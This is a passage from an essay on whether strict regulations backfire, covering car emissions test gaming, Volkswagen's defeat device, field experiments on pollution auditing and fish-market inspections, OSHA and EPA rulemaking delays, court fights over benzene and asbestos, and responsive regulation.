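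The weakest part of the study is its data, because people misremember their pay and a survey error can look like a violation. Clemens and Strain respond that random error wouldn't produce the pattern they found, in which violations didn't rise in the inflation-linked states. The US Department of Labor's *Understanding “wage theft”*, a 2026 review of the study, still rated the study's causal evidence as low because Clemens and Strain hadn't ensured that the workers they compared were similar before the increases. Other differences between those workers might therefore explain the result.

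### Cars that pass the test

Regulators usually enforce a standard by measuring something, and a firm can improve the measured result without improving what the regulator cares about. Economists call this gaming. The risk is especially high when the test takes place in a laboratory, under conditions the firm knows in advance.

In 2007, the European Union announced its first binding limit on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, an average of 130 grams per kilometre. It phased the limit in from 2012 and applied it fully from 2015. The limit required an 18% cut and was demanding by international standards. Carmakers would pay a penalty that rose with every gram over the limit. A company whose fleet stayed at the 2007 average would have owed about €1,280 per car.

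Official emissions figures came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver followed a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill for cars. Carmakers paid the companies that ran the test. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe how manufacturers could improve their results by taping over the car's seams, removing its side mirrors and roof racks, over-inflating the tyres, or tuning the engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds the test used. The rules didn't expressly prohibit carmakers from submitting modified cars, so some of this gaming was lawful avoidance.

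Reynaert and Sallee used fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over about eleven years to compare cars' fuel use on the road with their laboratory results. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap was fairly stable. It then grew, averaging more than 50% by the 2014 model year. About 65% of the improvement in laboratory results since the new policies began did not occur on the road.

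Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. But this was equally true of drivers with older cars, so it can't easily explain why the gap grew. The timing doesn't show that the EU limit caused this growth, because several countries began taxing cars according to the same test results at about the same time, which also rewarded better scores.

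Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, estimated how much the EU limit itself achieved. Official emissions fell by 14% between the announcement and 2011, and almost every manufacturer reached the target before it became binding. In a simulation of the car market, however, actual emissions fell by only 5%, against the target of 18%. The estimate depends on assumptions about what buyers want and what the technology costs, but it gives some idea of how far official figures can differ from actual emissions when no manufacturer appears to be breaking the rule.

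The EU penalty increased with the size of the violation, but it was based on the laboratory result. Improving that result by taping over a seam reduced the penalty as much as an equal improvement from a cleaner engine, and cost far less.

Would a less demanding limit have cut emissions by more than 5%? Neither study tests this. They compare the limit with having no limit, and by that standard it did some good. Reynaert does simulate a different design, in which every manufacturer faces the same target instead of one adjusted for the weight of its cars. The actual cut would then have been 11%, more than double. Reynaert (2020) also calculates that better testing would have saved much more carbon dioxide, although it would have raised car prices. So a better-designed rule could have achieved more without demanding less. (The EU has since softened some of its later car targets, for political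 and economic reasons.)

Reynaert and Sallee calculate that car buyers gained overall from the gaming, even when it misled them, because carmakers passed on some of their savings through lower prices. The extra carbon dioxide harmed everyone else.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected when they were being tested for emissions. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by driving diesel cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the deception and later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

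Volkswagen's fraud was evasion, unlike taping over a seam, and it involved nitrogen oxides rather than the carbon dioxide measured in the other studies. American limits on nitrogen oxides were stricter than European ones, and meeting them without cheating would have made Volkswagen's diesel cars more expensive or less convenient to own. The case fits the idea that strict limits tempt firms to cheat. But we can't tell from one company's fraud how much its cars would have polluted under a milder limit, or how many other firms build cleaner engines because of a strict one.

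### Changing the inspections instead of the rule

Regulators may be able to reduce cheating without changing the standard. Two field experiments tested this by randomly varying how officials enforced existing rules.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement for a random group of plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a set fee from a central fund, and independent teams repeated some of the measurements.

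Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, when many of the plants were well above it. Auditors reported more truthfully under the new system, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because plants were randomly assigned to the two systems, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of regions or states. The limit never changed, so the experiment shows that honest measurement can make an existing limit more effective, but not what would have happened if the regulator had tightened it.

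The other experiment took place in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular but overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the government to vary inspections across 106 groups of market stalls. A seller caught with illegal hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish. Undercover shoppers then tried to buy hake at the stalls.

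Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by about 18 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections, but some sellers began hiding hake in coolers. Others put it on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban, an excuse inspectors tended to accept. Once the researchers counted these sales, the estimated reduction fell to 13 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Among stalls in inspected areas still selling hake at the end of the month, nearly 70% were hiding it or claiming it was frozen.

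When inspectors came on a regular schedule, illegal sales of every kind fell by 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. They fell by 19 points when sellers couldn't predict the visits. Sellers move between several markets during the week, and they appear to have learned which markets inspectors visited and sold hake in the others.

More frequent inspections may even have helped sellers. Weekly visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 16 percentage points, and more frequent visits reduced it by only 7, perhaps because sellers learned more with each visit about what inspectors overlooked. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say the frequent visits backfired, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also lasted only a month, and the shoppers recorded whether a stall had hake but not how much it sold, so they would have missed a drop in sales at stalls that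 moved their fish from an open display to a cooler, which may have been large.

A separate campaign told shoppers about the ban and asked them not to buy hake. The campaign reduced hake sales by about 13 percentage points, nearly as much as inspections did, and sellers in areas with only the campaign didn't hide or freeze their fish. Hiding fish can help sellers evade inspectors, but it isn't a profitable response to a campaign aimed at customers.

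### Lawful ways around a rule

Firms don't need to cheat if they can lawfully move an activity outside a rule, as Millimet and Roy found with foreign investment and strict American states. Banking is another example. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses if loans go bad. Riskier loans require more capital, which makes them more expensive for a bank to hold. Investment funds and other non-banks can often buy the same loans without meeting that requirement.

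*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer, Meisenzahl and colleagues, 2021) tracked large American corporate loans that several lenders had funded together. It relied on unexpected features of the American version of new international capital rules, which tightened requirements for some banks more than others. Banks short of capital kept less of these loans, and non-banks took over more of them, especially where the loans required more capital. Comparing lenders within the same loan helped rule out a change in borrowers as the explanation.

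It is harder to tell whether this made the financial system less safe. Banks carried less risk, which was partly the point of the rules, but the risk didn't disappear. During the 2008 financial crisis, loans held by non-banks with unstable funding were less likely to be renewed, and their prices swung more. Moving loans out of banks could make the system less safe if the new holders are fragile enough, or safer if they are investors who can afford the losses. Counting only the risk that remains in banks would make the rules look more successful than they were.

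A firm can also redesign its product to qualify for a weaker version of the rule. Many countries set easier fuel economy targets for heavier or larger cars. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japan, where the target dropped in steps at particular weights. If a car was just below one of these thresholds, its maker could qualify for an easier target by adding a few kilograms.

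Many cars weighed just enough to cross a threshold. When the government introduced a new schedule with different thresholds, cars began to cluster at the new ones. This is strong evidence that manufacturers were responding to the rule, because drivers have no reason to prefer those exact weights or to change their preference when the schedule changes. The extra weight was lawful, but it increased fuel use and made the cars more dangerous to others in a collision. It therefore offset part of the standard's benefit, though the study doesn't show that it cancelled all of it.

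The EU also gave heavier cars an easier target, but its limit rose smoothly with weight instead of in steps, by 4.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for every extra 100 kilograms. Reynaert found no sign that manufacturers had changed the weight of their cars in response, at least by 2011. One likely reason is that a small increase in weight never brought a large reward. Manufacturers could also game the laboratory test more cheaply, which may have made redesign unnecessary.

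Regulators like thresholds because they are simple to write and check. But a firm can also see exactly how far it must move to escape the rule, as when chip companies redesigned products to fall below American export limits. A threshold works better when a firm must give up something it values to cross it, and a carmaker gives up relatively little by adding weight.

### Which studies bear on backfire?

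Studies of cheating often appear together as evidence against strict rules, but some of them never varied how strict the rule was.

| Study | What varied | Main response | Did the stricter rule do worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karplus and colleagues | Pollution limit, by region | Possible falsification, open violation | Possibly, but the regions weren't comparable |
| Fisman and Wei | Tax rate, by product | Mislabelling, undervaluing | Possibly, for revenue at high rates |
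| Clemens and Strain | Size and timing of wage increases | Underpayment | No, average pay rose |
| Reynaert | New limit against no limit | Test gaming | Not tested against a milder limit |
| Irani and colleagues | Capital requirement, by bank | Loans moved to non-banks | Unclear for the whole system |
| Ito and Sallee | Fuel economy target, by weight | Heavier cars | Benefit partly offset |
| Duflo and colleagues | Auditors' incentives | More honest reports, less pollution | Not tested |
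| Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak | Timing and frequency of inspections | Hiding, false claims, changing markets | Not tested |

None of these studies shows a safety rule backfiring. The study of Chinese power plants comes closest among the pollution cases, but the few isolated plants in key regions were already much cleaner than plants elsewhere. The tariff study has far more data and a plausible point at which a higher rate starts to reduce revenue, although that point shifts with small changes in the estimate.

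The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that firms evade and avoid rules more as the rules become more expensive to obey. Customs records and wage surveys show this, and chimney readings probably do too. But a rule can achieve less than intended without backfiring. In the wage study, even the highest estimate of extra underpayment was only about a sixth of the workers' gains.

The two experiments suggest that the usual advice to relax a rule that firms are breaking isn't always right. In Gujarat, pollution fell under an unchanged limit once auditors no longer depended on the plants for their pay. When China tightened its sulphur dioxide limit, the penalty for falsifying data was still lighter than the penalty for exceeding the limit. If plants in key regions did falsify their readings, the limit of 50 might have been too strict, or the penalty for falsifying might have been too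 small. The satellite data can't show which, because no region combined the strict limit with a heavy penalty for false data.

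## Do very strict mandates get fought off, stalled or repealed?

A strict rule can fail before any firm has to decide whether to obey it. The agency responsible may put off writing it, a court may strike it down, or legislators may repeal it. Meanwhile, firms operate under the old rule or none at all.

Mendeloff (1981), in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, argued that American agencies had regulated toxic substances too strictly and too seldom, and that the strictness helped to explain why there were so few rules. He developed the argument in a book, *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation: How Overregulation Causes Underregulation at OSHA* (1988), about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets American workplace standards.

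### Strict rules, and few of them

Mendeloff used "too strictly" to mean that the last part of a required reduction cost more than it was worth. He cited estimates that OSHA's arsenic standard cost $20.2 million for each cancer death it prevented, and that its standard for acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, cost $3.5 million. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs implied that preventing a death was worth between about $200,000 and $5 million. The cost estimates were averages, and the last part of a reduction usually costs more. OSHA had cut exposure to acrylonitrile from 20 parts per million to 2, and Mendeloff thought that going from 3 to 2 had probably cost at least twice the average for each death prevented.

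Meanwhile, most suspected hazards had no rule. OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards in about a decade, and 14 were rare carcinogens covered in a single rulemaking that set no exposure limits. It had not yet acted on more than 30 limits recommended by the government's occupational health institute. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had regulated only four air pollutants under a law that required an "ample margin of safety", and it was studying 36 more with no rules expected soon.

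Mendeloff compared an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure by 95%, with one that issues five, each cutting exposure by 50%. He thought the second agency would very probably prevent deaths at a lower average cost. It could also prevent more deaths. If the hazards are equally harmful and harm falls in proportion to exposure, the five 50% cuts remove more than two and a half times as much harm as the one 95% cut. Even two 50% cuts would remove slightly more.

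But hazards are rarely equal. By Mendeloff's own figures, asbestos accounted for almost 90% of the fatal cancers that five OSHA standards were expected to prevent. Suppose one hazard causes 90% of the harm and four others share the rest. Cutting the largest by 95% removes 85.5% of the total, while halving all five removes only 50%. So the case for issuing more rules and making them milder is weaker if an agency hasn't yet dealt with its worst hazard. Mendeloff accepted that nobody had done the analysis needed to tell whether the agencies had already tackled the biggest problems. He also thought that, ideally, each standard should reflect its own costs and benefits. The asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 per death prevented, so it could be strict and still be worth the money.

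OSHA usually sought the strictest standard that would survive in court. Mendeloff argued that this slowed the agency mainly because it had to gather more evidence, first for judges and later for White House reviewers as well. Strictness also gave companies more reason to sue. They had challenged every major OSHA rule except the 1977 acrylonitrile standard, which was less strict than was technically feasible but still reduced exposure by 90%. A rule can therefore demand a great deal without ending up in court. Milder rules could also bring lawsuits from unions and environmental groups, but Mendeloff expected fewer of these because such groups had less money for lawyers.

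He suspected that political tolerance was limited too. Many people who would let the government make an industry spend $1 billion a year to prevent 100 cancers might balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, even though the cost per cancer is the same. A few very strict rules could therefore use up the support that many moderate ones would need.

Mendeloff considered the conceptual argument strong, but wrote that the claim about lost health benefits rested on "a much weaker empirical case". He also listed other reasons for the small number of rules, including the normal difficulties of a new agency, a shortage of good staff and uncertain science.

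### The "ample margin of safety"

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the air pollution law that Mendeloff mentioned, is a better test of the idea. Graham (1985), in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, explains how it worked. In 1970, Congress told the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit emissions of each to a level that protected public health with an ample margin of safety. After listing a pollutant, the agency had 180 days to propose a standard and another 180 to make it final. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, unless they obtained a waiver of up to two years. Citizens could sue the agency if it missed a deadline. The law didn't expressly allow the EPA to consider cost or technical feasibility.

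The requirement for an ample margin of safety was hard to apply to carcinogens. The EPA assumed that any dose carried some risk, so the only emission limit that met the requirement might be zero, which could close whole industries.

The agency did have discretion over whether to list a pollutant, and it slowed that step down. It began requiring a full health assessment before each listing, which took one to two years to draft and another three to six months to review. In 1977, the EPA identified 37 pollutants as priorities. By June 1983, it had started assessments for 19 of them, and its scientific advisers had approved two. When the EPA did regulate a carcinogen, it quietly set a milder standard than the law seemed to require. For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, it waited almost three years after learning that the gas caused cancer in people, then asked for the best available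 technology instead of zero emissions.

"The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation", a 1990 article by the legal scholar John Dwyer, named this kind of law. Dwyer called such mandates "more symbolic than functional", a criticism that Giovinazzo discusses in a later law review article. They set a goal of an environment free of risk without explaining how anyone could reach it. In Dwyer's account, legislators take credit for the promise and leave the agency to choose between shutting factories and disregarding the statute, and the agency can avoid both by delaying.

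The record of section 112 fits this diagnosis well, with two qualifications. First, Graham points out that Congress had only a few especially dangerous pollutants in mind in 1970, so a short list was not in itself a failure. Second, the strict deadlines helped produce the few rules there were. The EPA issued its final standards for asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after an environmental group obtained a court order. A law with a less strict goal and no enforceable deadlines might have produced even less.

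### What happened after Congress changed the law

In 1990, Congress rewrote section 112 of the Clean Air Act. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to set limits industry by industry, based on what well-controlled plants were already achieving. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Development of Maximum Achievable Control Technology Standards*, the agency ranks the existing plants in an industry by how much of their pollution they remove, and the average of the best 12% becomes the minimum for all of them. If an industry has fewer than 30 plants, the agency averages the best five. The EPA no longer had to determine a safe level of exposure before acting, but it had to review the remaining health risk eight years after setting each standard.

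| | 1970 to 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the pollutants | EPA, one at a time | Congress, which listed 189 |
| Basis for the limit | Health, with an "ample margin of safety" | What the best-controlled plants achieved |
| Output | Standards for seven pollutants in 20 years | 96 rules for large industrial plants by 2004 |

The pace increased quickly. *EPA's Efforts to Issue Air Toxic Standards* (1995), by Congress's investigative office, the GAO, reports that the EPA had issued 26 of the first 45 standards by September 1995. The GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006) found that the EPA had completed all 96 rules for large plants by 2004, four years late. The old programme's total counts pollutants and the new one's counts industry rules, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean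 Air Act*, had warned that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. That was wrong as a forecast of how many rules the EPA would issue.

Congress asking for less only partly explains why the EPA issued more rules. A plant with poor controls now had to match the average of the best eighth of its industry, which could be expensive. But the agency needed much less proof, because it could survey existing plants instead of arguing about the risk from tiny doses. The change therefore supports Mendeloff's explanation for the delays better than it supports his remedy of cutting exposure by 50% instead of 95%. Congress also took the choice of pollutants away from the agency, and that alone might have sped things up.

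The new law still required a lot of the EPA itself. According to Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006), the agency had met 12 of the law's 453 requirements on time and 202 late, and another 89 were overdue. It had issued only 16 of 70 standards for small sources such as dry cleaners, which together produced about a third of toxic air emissions.

Section 112 is the most plausible case of backfire among the rules discussed so far. The health-based law produced standards for seven pollutants in twenty years, and it probably protected people less than a technology-based law would have in that time. But nobody has measured the difference in lives or illness, and GAO found that the EPA had no reliable data on how much even the later rules had reduced risk.

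### Budgets and hostile administrations

Agencies can also be slow because they are short of money or because their leaders don't want to regulate. In *Reorienting OSHA*, Shapiro and McGarity (1989) examined why OSHA had completed only 24 health rules for specific substances in 17 years. They partly blamed poor management and priorities, but mainly blamed outside constraints. Staffing across regulatory agencies fell by 11% in the first five years of the Reagan administration. OSHA's scientific advice came from an institute in a different government department. Between 1973 and 1986, OSHA spent a total of about 29 months without a head.

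Shapiro and McGarity also point out that companies have an incentive to delay almost any costly rule. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so it has reason to supply data and help the agency finish. A factory owner can keep operating while OSHA writes a rule, and each year of delay saves a year of compliance costs. Stricter rules make delay more valuable, but the incentive exists under mild ones too. How a law assigns the cost of delay may matter as much as how much the law requires.

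Funding was also a problem under the technology-based law. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1991) warned that the EPA hadn't requested enough money to meet the new deadlines. Between 2003 and 2005, the programme's share of the agency's clean air budget fell from at least 18% to 12%. Officials gave the programme a lower priority than smog, which they thought did more harm.

Politics affected OSHA too. The Center for Public Integrity's *Unequal Risk* (2015) describes a productive period under President Carter in the late 1970s, when the agency issued standards for benzene, arsenic, lead and other substances. That period ended when Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election and appointed a construction executive to run the agency. The statute hadn't changed, so its strictness can't explain the slowdown by itself. But the Supreme Court had struck down the benzene standard only months before the election, so the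 new administration's effect is hard to separate from the ruling's.

Section 112 had stalled under administrations of both parties. Carter's EPA listed three air pollutants, proposed standards for one and finished none. Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, listed no pollutants and proposed no standards in about two years. Graham concludes that "sinister political forces" weren't the whole explanation, because all five people who had led the agency had administered the section ineffectively.

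During the Carter administration, OSHA issued several very strict standards under a law that told it to protect workers "to the extent feasible". The EPA's law had no such limit, and the EPA issued no final standards for hazardous air pollutants. The agencies differed in leadership and much else, so this isn't proof. But it suggests that an agency with enough political support can enact a severe rule, while even sympathetic officials may fail to put a literally impossible one into effect.

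### Benzene and asbestos in court

In 1971, OSHA adopted a limit of 10 ppm for benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. According to *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances* (1981), there was good evidence that long exposure at about 25 ppm and above was harmful. OSHA's general policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone showed otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It therefore cut the benzene limit to 1 ppm in 1978, at an initial cost of nearly $500 million.

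Industry sued, and an appeals court struck down the rule because OSHA hadn't shown that lowering the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm would bring any measurable benefit. In July 1980, the Supreme Court agreed with the result but for different reasons, holding that OSHA must first show that existing exposure posed a significant risk.

That ruling is weaker evidence against strictness than it first appears. The Supreme Court objected to the missing finding of risk, so a benzene limit of 5 ppm that relied on the same assumption about carcinogens might have lost too. Three other appeals courts had upheld strict OSHA standards for asbestos, coke-oven emissions and vinyl chloride, the last despite industry's claims that it was impossible to meet. A year after the benzene decision, the Supreme Court held that OSHA didn't have to weigh costs against benefits when it set such limits. OSHA issued the 1 ppm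 benzene limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk, and it remains in force.

The defeat still delayed the 1 ppm limit by nine years. Suppose OSHA could have secured a 5 ppm limit in 1978 and kept it, and that workers were exposed at exactly the legal limit. From 1978 to 1987, each worker would have been exposed to 5 ppm less than under the limit that stayed in force. After 1987, exposure is 4 ppm lower under the 1 ppm limit than it would have been under the 5 ppm limit, so a worker exposed since 1978 has less total exposure under the strict rule only after about 1998. Someone who worked with benzene from 1978 to 1990 would have been better off under the milder rule, while someone who started in 1987 is better off under the strict one. This calculation leaves out that the ruling also raised the burden of proof for later OSHA health standards, including mild ones.

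In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA ordered a phase-out of nearly all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law on dangerous chemicals. The law required the agency to choose the least burdensome way of dealing with an unreasonable risk. In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, holding that the agency had chosen a ban without properly examining less drastic options, such as labelling or limits on particular uses.

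This case fits the backfire theory better than the benzene case does, because the court objected directly to the agency's choice of the harshest remedy. The ruling also deterred the EPA, which for the next quarter-century didn't use the same power to ban any other chemical already on the market. Asbestos use in the United States fell steeply anyway, largely because companies feared lawsuits from people with asbestos diseases, so the ruling probably mattered less for asbestos than for other chemicals.

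Congress eventually strengthened the law in response, removing the requirement to choose the least burdensome option in 2016. In 2024, the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form that companies still imported into the country. The ban gives companies years to phase out some uses. Companies and trade groups challenged it in court. In June 2025, the Trump administration said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped the plan within weeks. A strict rule that fails can thus lead legislators to fix the law, though here that took 25 years.

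### The seat-belt interlock

Companies and their lawyers led the fights over benzene and asbestos, but the seat-belt interlock angered ordinary drivers. From August 1973, federal rules required new cars without airbags or automatic belts to have this device, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Heavy shopping on the passenger seat could also keep the car from starting. Many owners disconnected the interlock, and Congress received many complaints.

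In October 1974, Congress prohibited the government from requiring seat belt interlocks. It also barred regulators from requiring a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, a restriction that stayed in law until 2012. Because of the strict rule, the regulator lost a milder option that it might otherwise have kept, at a time when no American state required adults to wear seat belts.

It is less clear whether the interlock led to more deaths overall. Drivers of cars with working interlocks wore their belts more often, so the rule did some good while it lasted. The simple buzzers of the early 1970s seem to have had little effect, which suggests that Congress at first did little harm by restricting them. More persistent reminders in later cars raised belt use, and carmakers could fit them voluntarily, but regulators couldn't require the rest to do so.

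The seat-belt interlock was cheap compared with many pollution controls. It failed politically because millions of voters encountered it every time they drove. A rule that costs more but puts the burden on manufacturers may survive more easily, as the airbag requirement eventually did.

### Lobbying before a law passes

Opponents can also stop a strict law before it takes effect. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates how much lobbying contributed to the bill's failure. It combines lobbying records with forecasts of how the bill would change the value of publicly traded companies, to separate firms that expected to gain from those that expected to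 lose.

Firms expected to gain from the Waxman–Markey bill spent more on lobbying than firms expected to lose, but theLatter group's lobbying had more effect per dollar. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary by EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They put the expected cost to society of that reduction at $60 billion, which implies that failure to pass the bill cost roughly $460 billion. These probabilities come from a game-theoretic model, and nobody can check them against repeated attempts to pass the same bill.

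The study didn't compare Waxman-Markey with a less ambitious bill, but its estimate of a 42% chance of passage implies that a bill half as effective would have needed a chance above 84% to do more good on average. Such a bill would have met that threshold if it had been certain to escape serious opposition, but not if it had only raised the chance of passage to 70%.

The bill's sponsors could also have reduced opposition without weakening the cap. A project summary by emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that choosing carefully which firms received free permits could have made the bill more likely to pass. Free permits change who pays, but the total number of permits, and so the limit on emissions, can stay the same. The public then loses some revenue, but pollution doesn't increase. The sponsors of California's AI law instead weakened the law itself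 by cutting its maximum fine and dropping its audits.

### Europe's car targets

The European Union has eased its limits on carbon dioxide from new cars without repealing them. Existing rules required average emissions from 2025 to be 15% below their 2021 level and set large fines for carmakers that missed their targets. Electric cars had sold more slowly than many manufacturers expected, and the industry pressed for relief. In 2025, the EU allowed each company to meet its target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027, so a company can miss the target in the first year if it beats it later.

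The larger dispute is over the EU's 2023 decision that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide from their exhausts, a cut of 100%. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed lowering the required cut to 90%. Carmakers would have to offset the remaining 10% through low-carbon steel made in the EU or through cleaner fuels. The Commission also proposed more flexibility around the 2030 target. The plan needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments, and the argument over it ran into 2026.

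So far this looks like shortfall. A 90% cut is still far deeper than the 55% already required for 2030, and if the EU had asked for 70% in 2023, carmakers might have lobbied that down too. An ambitious target can leave room for concessions, as long as legislators lower it instead of abolishing it.

However, when regulators back down, companies that invested early in electric cars lose part of their advantage over those that waited. California's regulators had also postponed their electric-car mandate, first adopted in 1990, more than once. A manufacturer that has seen regulators back down several times may reasonably bet that they will do so again, and spend its money on lobbying instead of engineering.

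## Does it matter whether the people bound by a rule find it reasonable?

The seat-belt interlock cost little, yet drivers hated it so much that Congress stopped the government from requiring it. Managers can react very differently to two rules that cost their firm the same if they believe that one prevents accidents and the other is pointless. The standard economic model leaves out such beliefs because it assumes that firms weigh only costs and penalties. Some scholars of regulation think these beliefs matter a great deal, because people who resent a rule put less effort into safety and more into resisting the rule.

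### Ten lunchroom doors

*Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982), a study of American inspectors and the businesses they visit, describes a dispute at an aluminium smelter. An OSHA rule required public gathering places, such as restaurants, to have a second exit, and an inspector applied it to the smelter's ten small lunchrooms. In theory, spilled molten metal could start a fire in the corridor outside and trap the workers. The company's safety director replied that nothing like this had happened in 15 years, and that the lunchrooms had cinder-block walls and nothing to burn except a wooden door. New exits would cost $6,000 each, or $60,000 in all, and he said he could use the money to reduce real risks elsewhere.

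The company's plants received about 225 citations a year, and the company had paid $25,000 in fines over seven years, or about $16 per citation. Fines that small can hardly explain the director's anger. He objected to spending money on something he thought made nobody safer.

A rule can be worthwhile across the whole economy and still be pointless in a particular building. Bardach and Kagan call this "site-level unreasonableness" and argue that it causes most of the discontent with regulation. People complain much more about what a particular inspector made them do than about the total cost of regulation.

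Bardach and Kagan didn't investigate the smelter dispute, so the account is the company's. They also set out how an OSHA official might reply. The agency oversees almost five million workplaces and can't write a separate rule for each. Inspectors who could waive rules on the spot would be open to bribery and intimidation. And a company that protects its workers equally well in some other way can apply for an exemption.

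Bardach and Kagan argue that if inspectors apply every rule literally and punish every breach, firms organise to resist and teach one another how to fight the agency. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes how this can escalate, with firms looking for loopholes and the state writing ever more specific rules to close them. Inspectors then concentrate on simple, visible violations and miss deeper problems. A strict rule could therefore reduce safety by ending firms' cooperation on hazards the rule doesn't cover.

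Managers at strictly regulated firms don't always complain that regulation is unreasonable. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a review of research on enforcement, cites interviews with managers at electroplating and chemical plants who didn't. Resistance may also be a cause of tough enforcement rather than a result of it. Officials regulating surface mines in the western United States mostly dealt with large companies that employed environmental specialists and cooperated. Officials in the east dealt with much smaller firms, which often didn't cooperate, and used legal sanctions more often.

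### Persuasion first, then penalties

Ayres and Braithwaite propose responsive regulation, in which an agency starts with persuasion and punishes firms that don't respond. An inspector who finds a violation explains the problem and asks the firm to fix it. If the firm refuses, the agency issues a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Once the firm complies, the agency goes back to persuasion.

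This approach should suit firms with different motives. A firm that cares only about money gains by cooperating, because cheating brings penalties that stop when the firm reforms. The political scientist John Scholz had already reached that conclusion by treating enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat but both do better if both cooperate. A manager who wants to do the right thing also has reason to cooperate, because the inspector hasn't treated them as a crook.

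Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including nursing homes. Profit-making homes often agreed to expensive changes when an inspector asked, even in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. One administrator said that inspectors from a particular agency were demoralising because they "always assume the worst". Regulators also told the researchers about owners who let the government close their homes because they so resented being told how to care for residents. The standard model can't easily explain either behaviour. But the book doesn't report how many homes behaved in these ways, and the homes may have been more agreeable with a researcher in the room.

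Ayres and Braithwaite expect persuasion to work better when the agency can impose severe penalties, as long as it also has milder ones to use first, so none of this is an argument for weak laws. An agency whose only penalty is closing a plant will rarely use it, and firms will know that. California's AI law has a low maximum fine, so officials have little to escalate to against a large developer.

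Persuasion also requires a continuing relationship between regulator and firm. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that a firm that cares only about profit and will deal with the regulator just once has a strong incentive to cheat. Waiting to see whether a firm cooperates is also a poor plan if its first serious violation could kill many people.

Ayres and Braithwaite support their approach with a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, an American price-control official during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey if the threat of punishing the 5% was credible. The Cato Institute (2024) traces this saying to a wartime ban on driving for pleasure. Police could hardly enforce the ban because they couldn't tell a leisurely drive from a visit to a sick relative, and Bowles concluded that governments should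 avoid unenforceable laws. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many companies would obey a modern safety rule.

### What later tests found

Responsive regulation is a famous theory, but it has had few direct tests. Nielsen and Parker (2009) observed in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested it as a whole. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), Jeroen van der Heijden began his review of whether it works with more than 1,000 journal articles that cited the book and narrowed them to 30.

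In a later study of Australian businesses, Parker and Nielsen asked how firms saw the country's competition and consumer regulator. Firms that saw it as a threat did somewhat more to manage compliance. Those that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards complying. This fits the theory, although firms that already obey the law may find it easier to think well of the regulator. Only a minority of firms saw the regulator as responsive in the way the theory recommends.

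Inspectors may also struggle to put the theory into practice. Mascini and van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that inspectors handled comparable cases in different styles. Firms also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be. If firms take a friendly warning as a threat, an agency can provoke resentment while believing it is persuading them.

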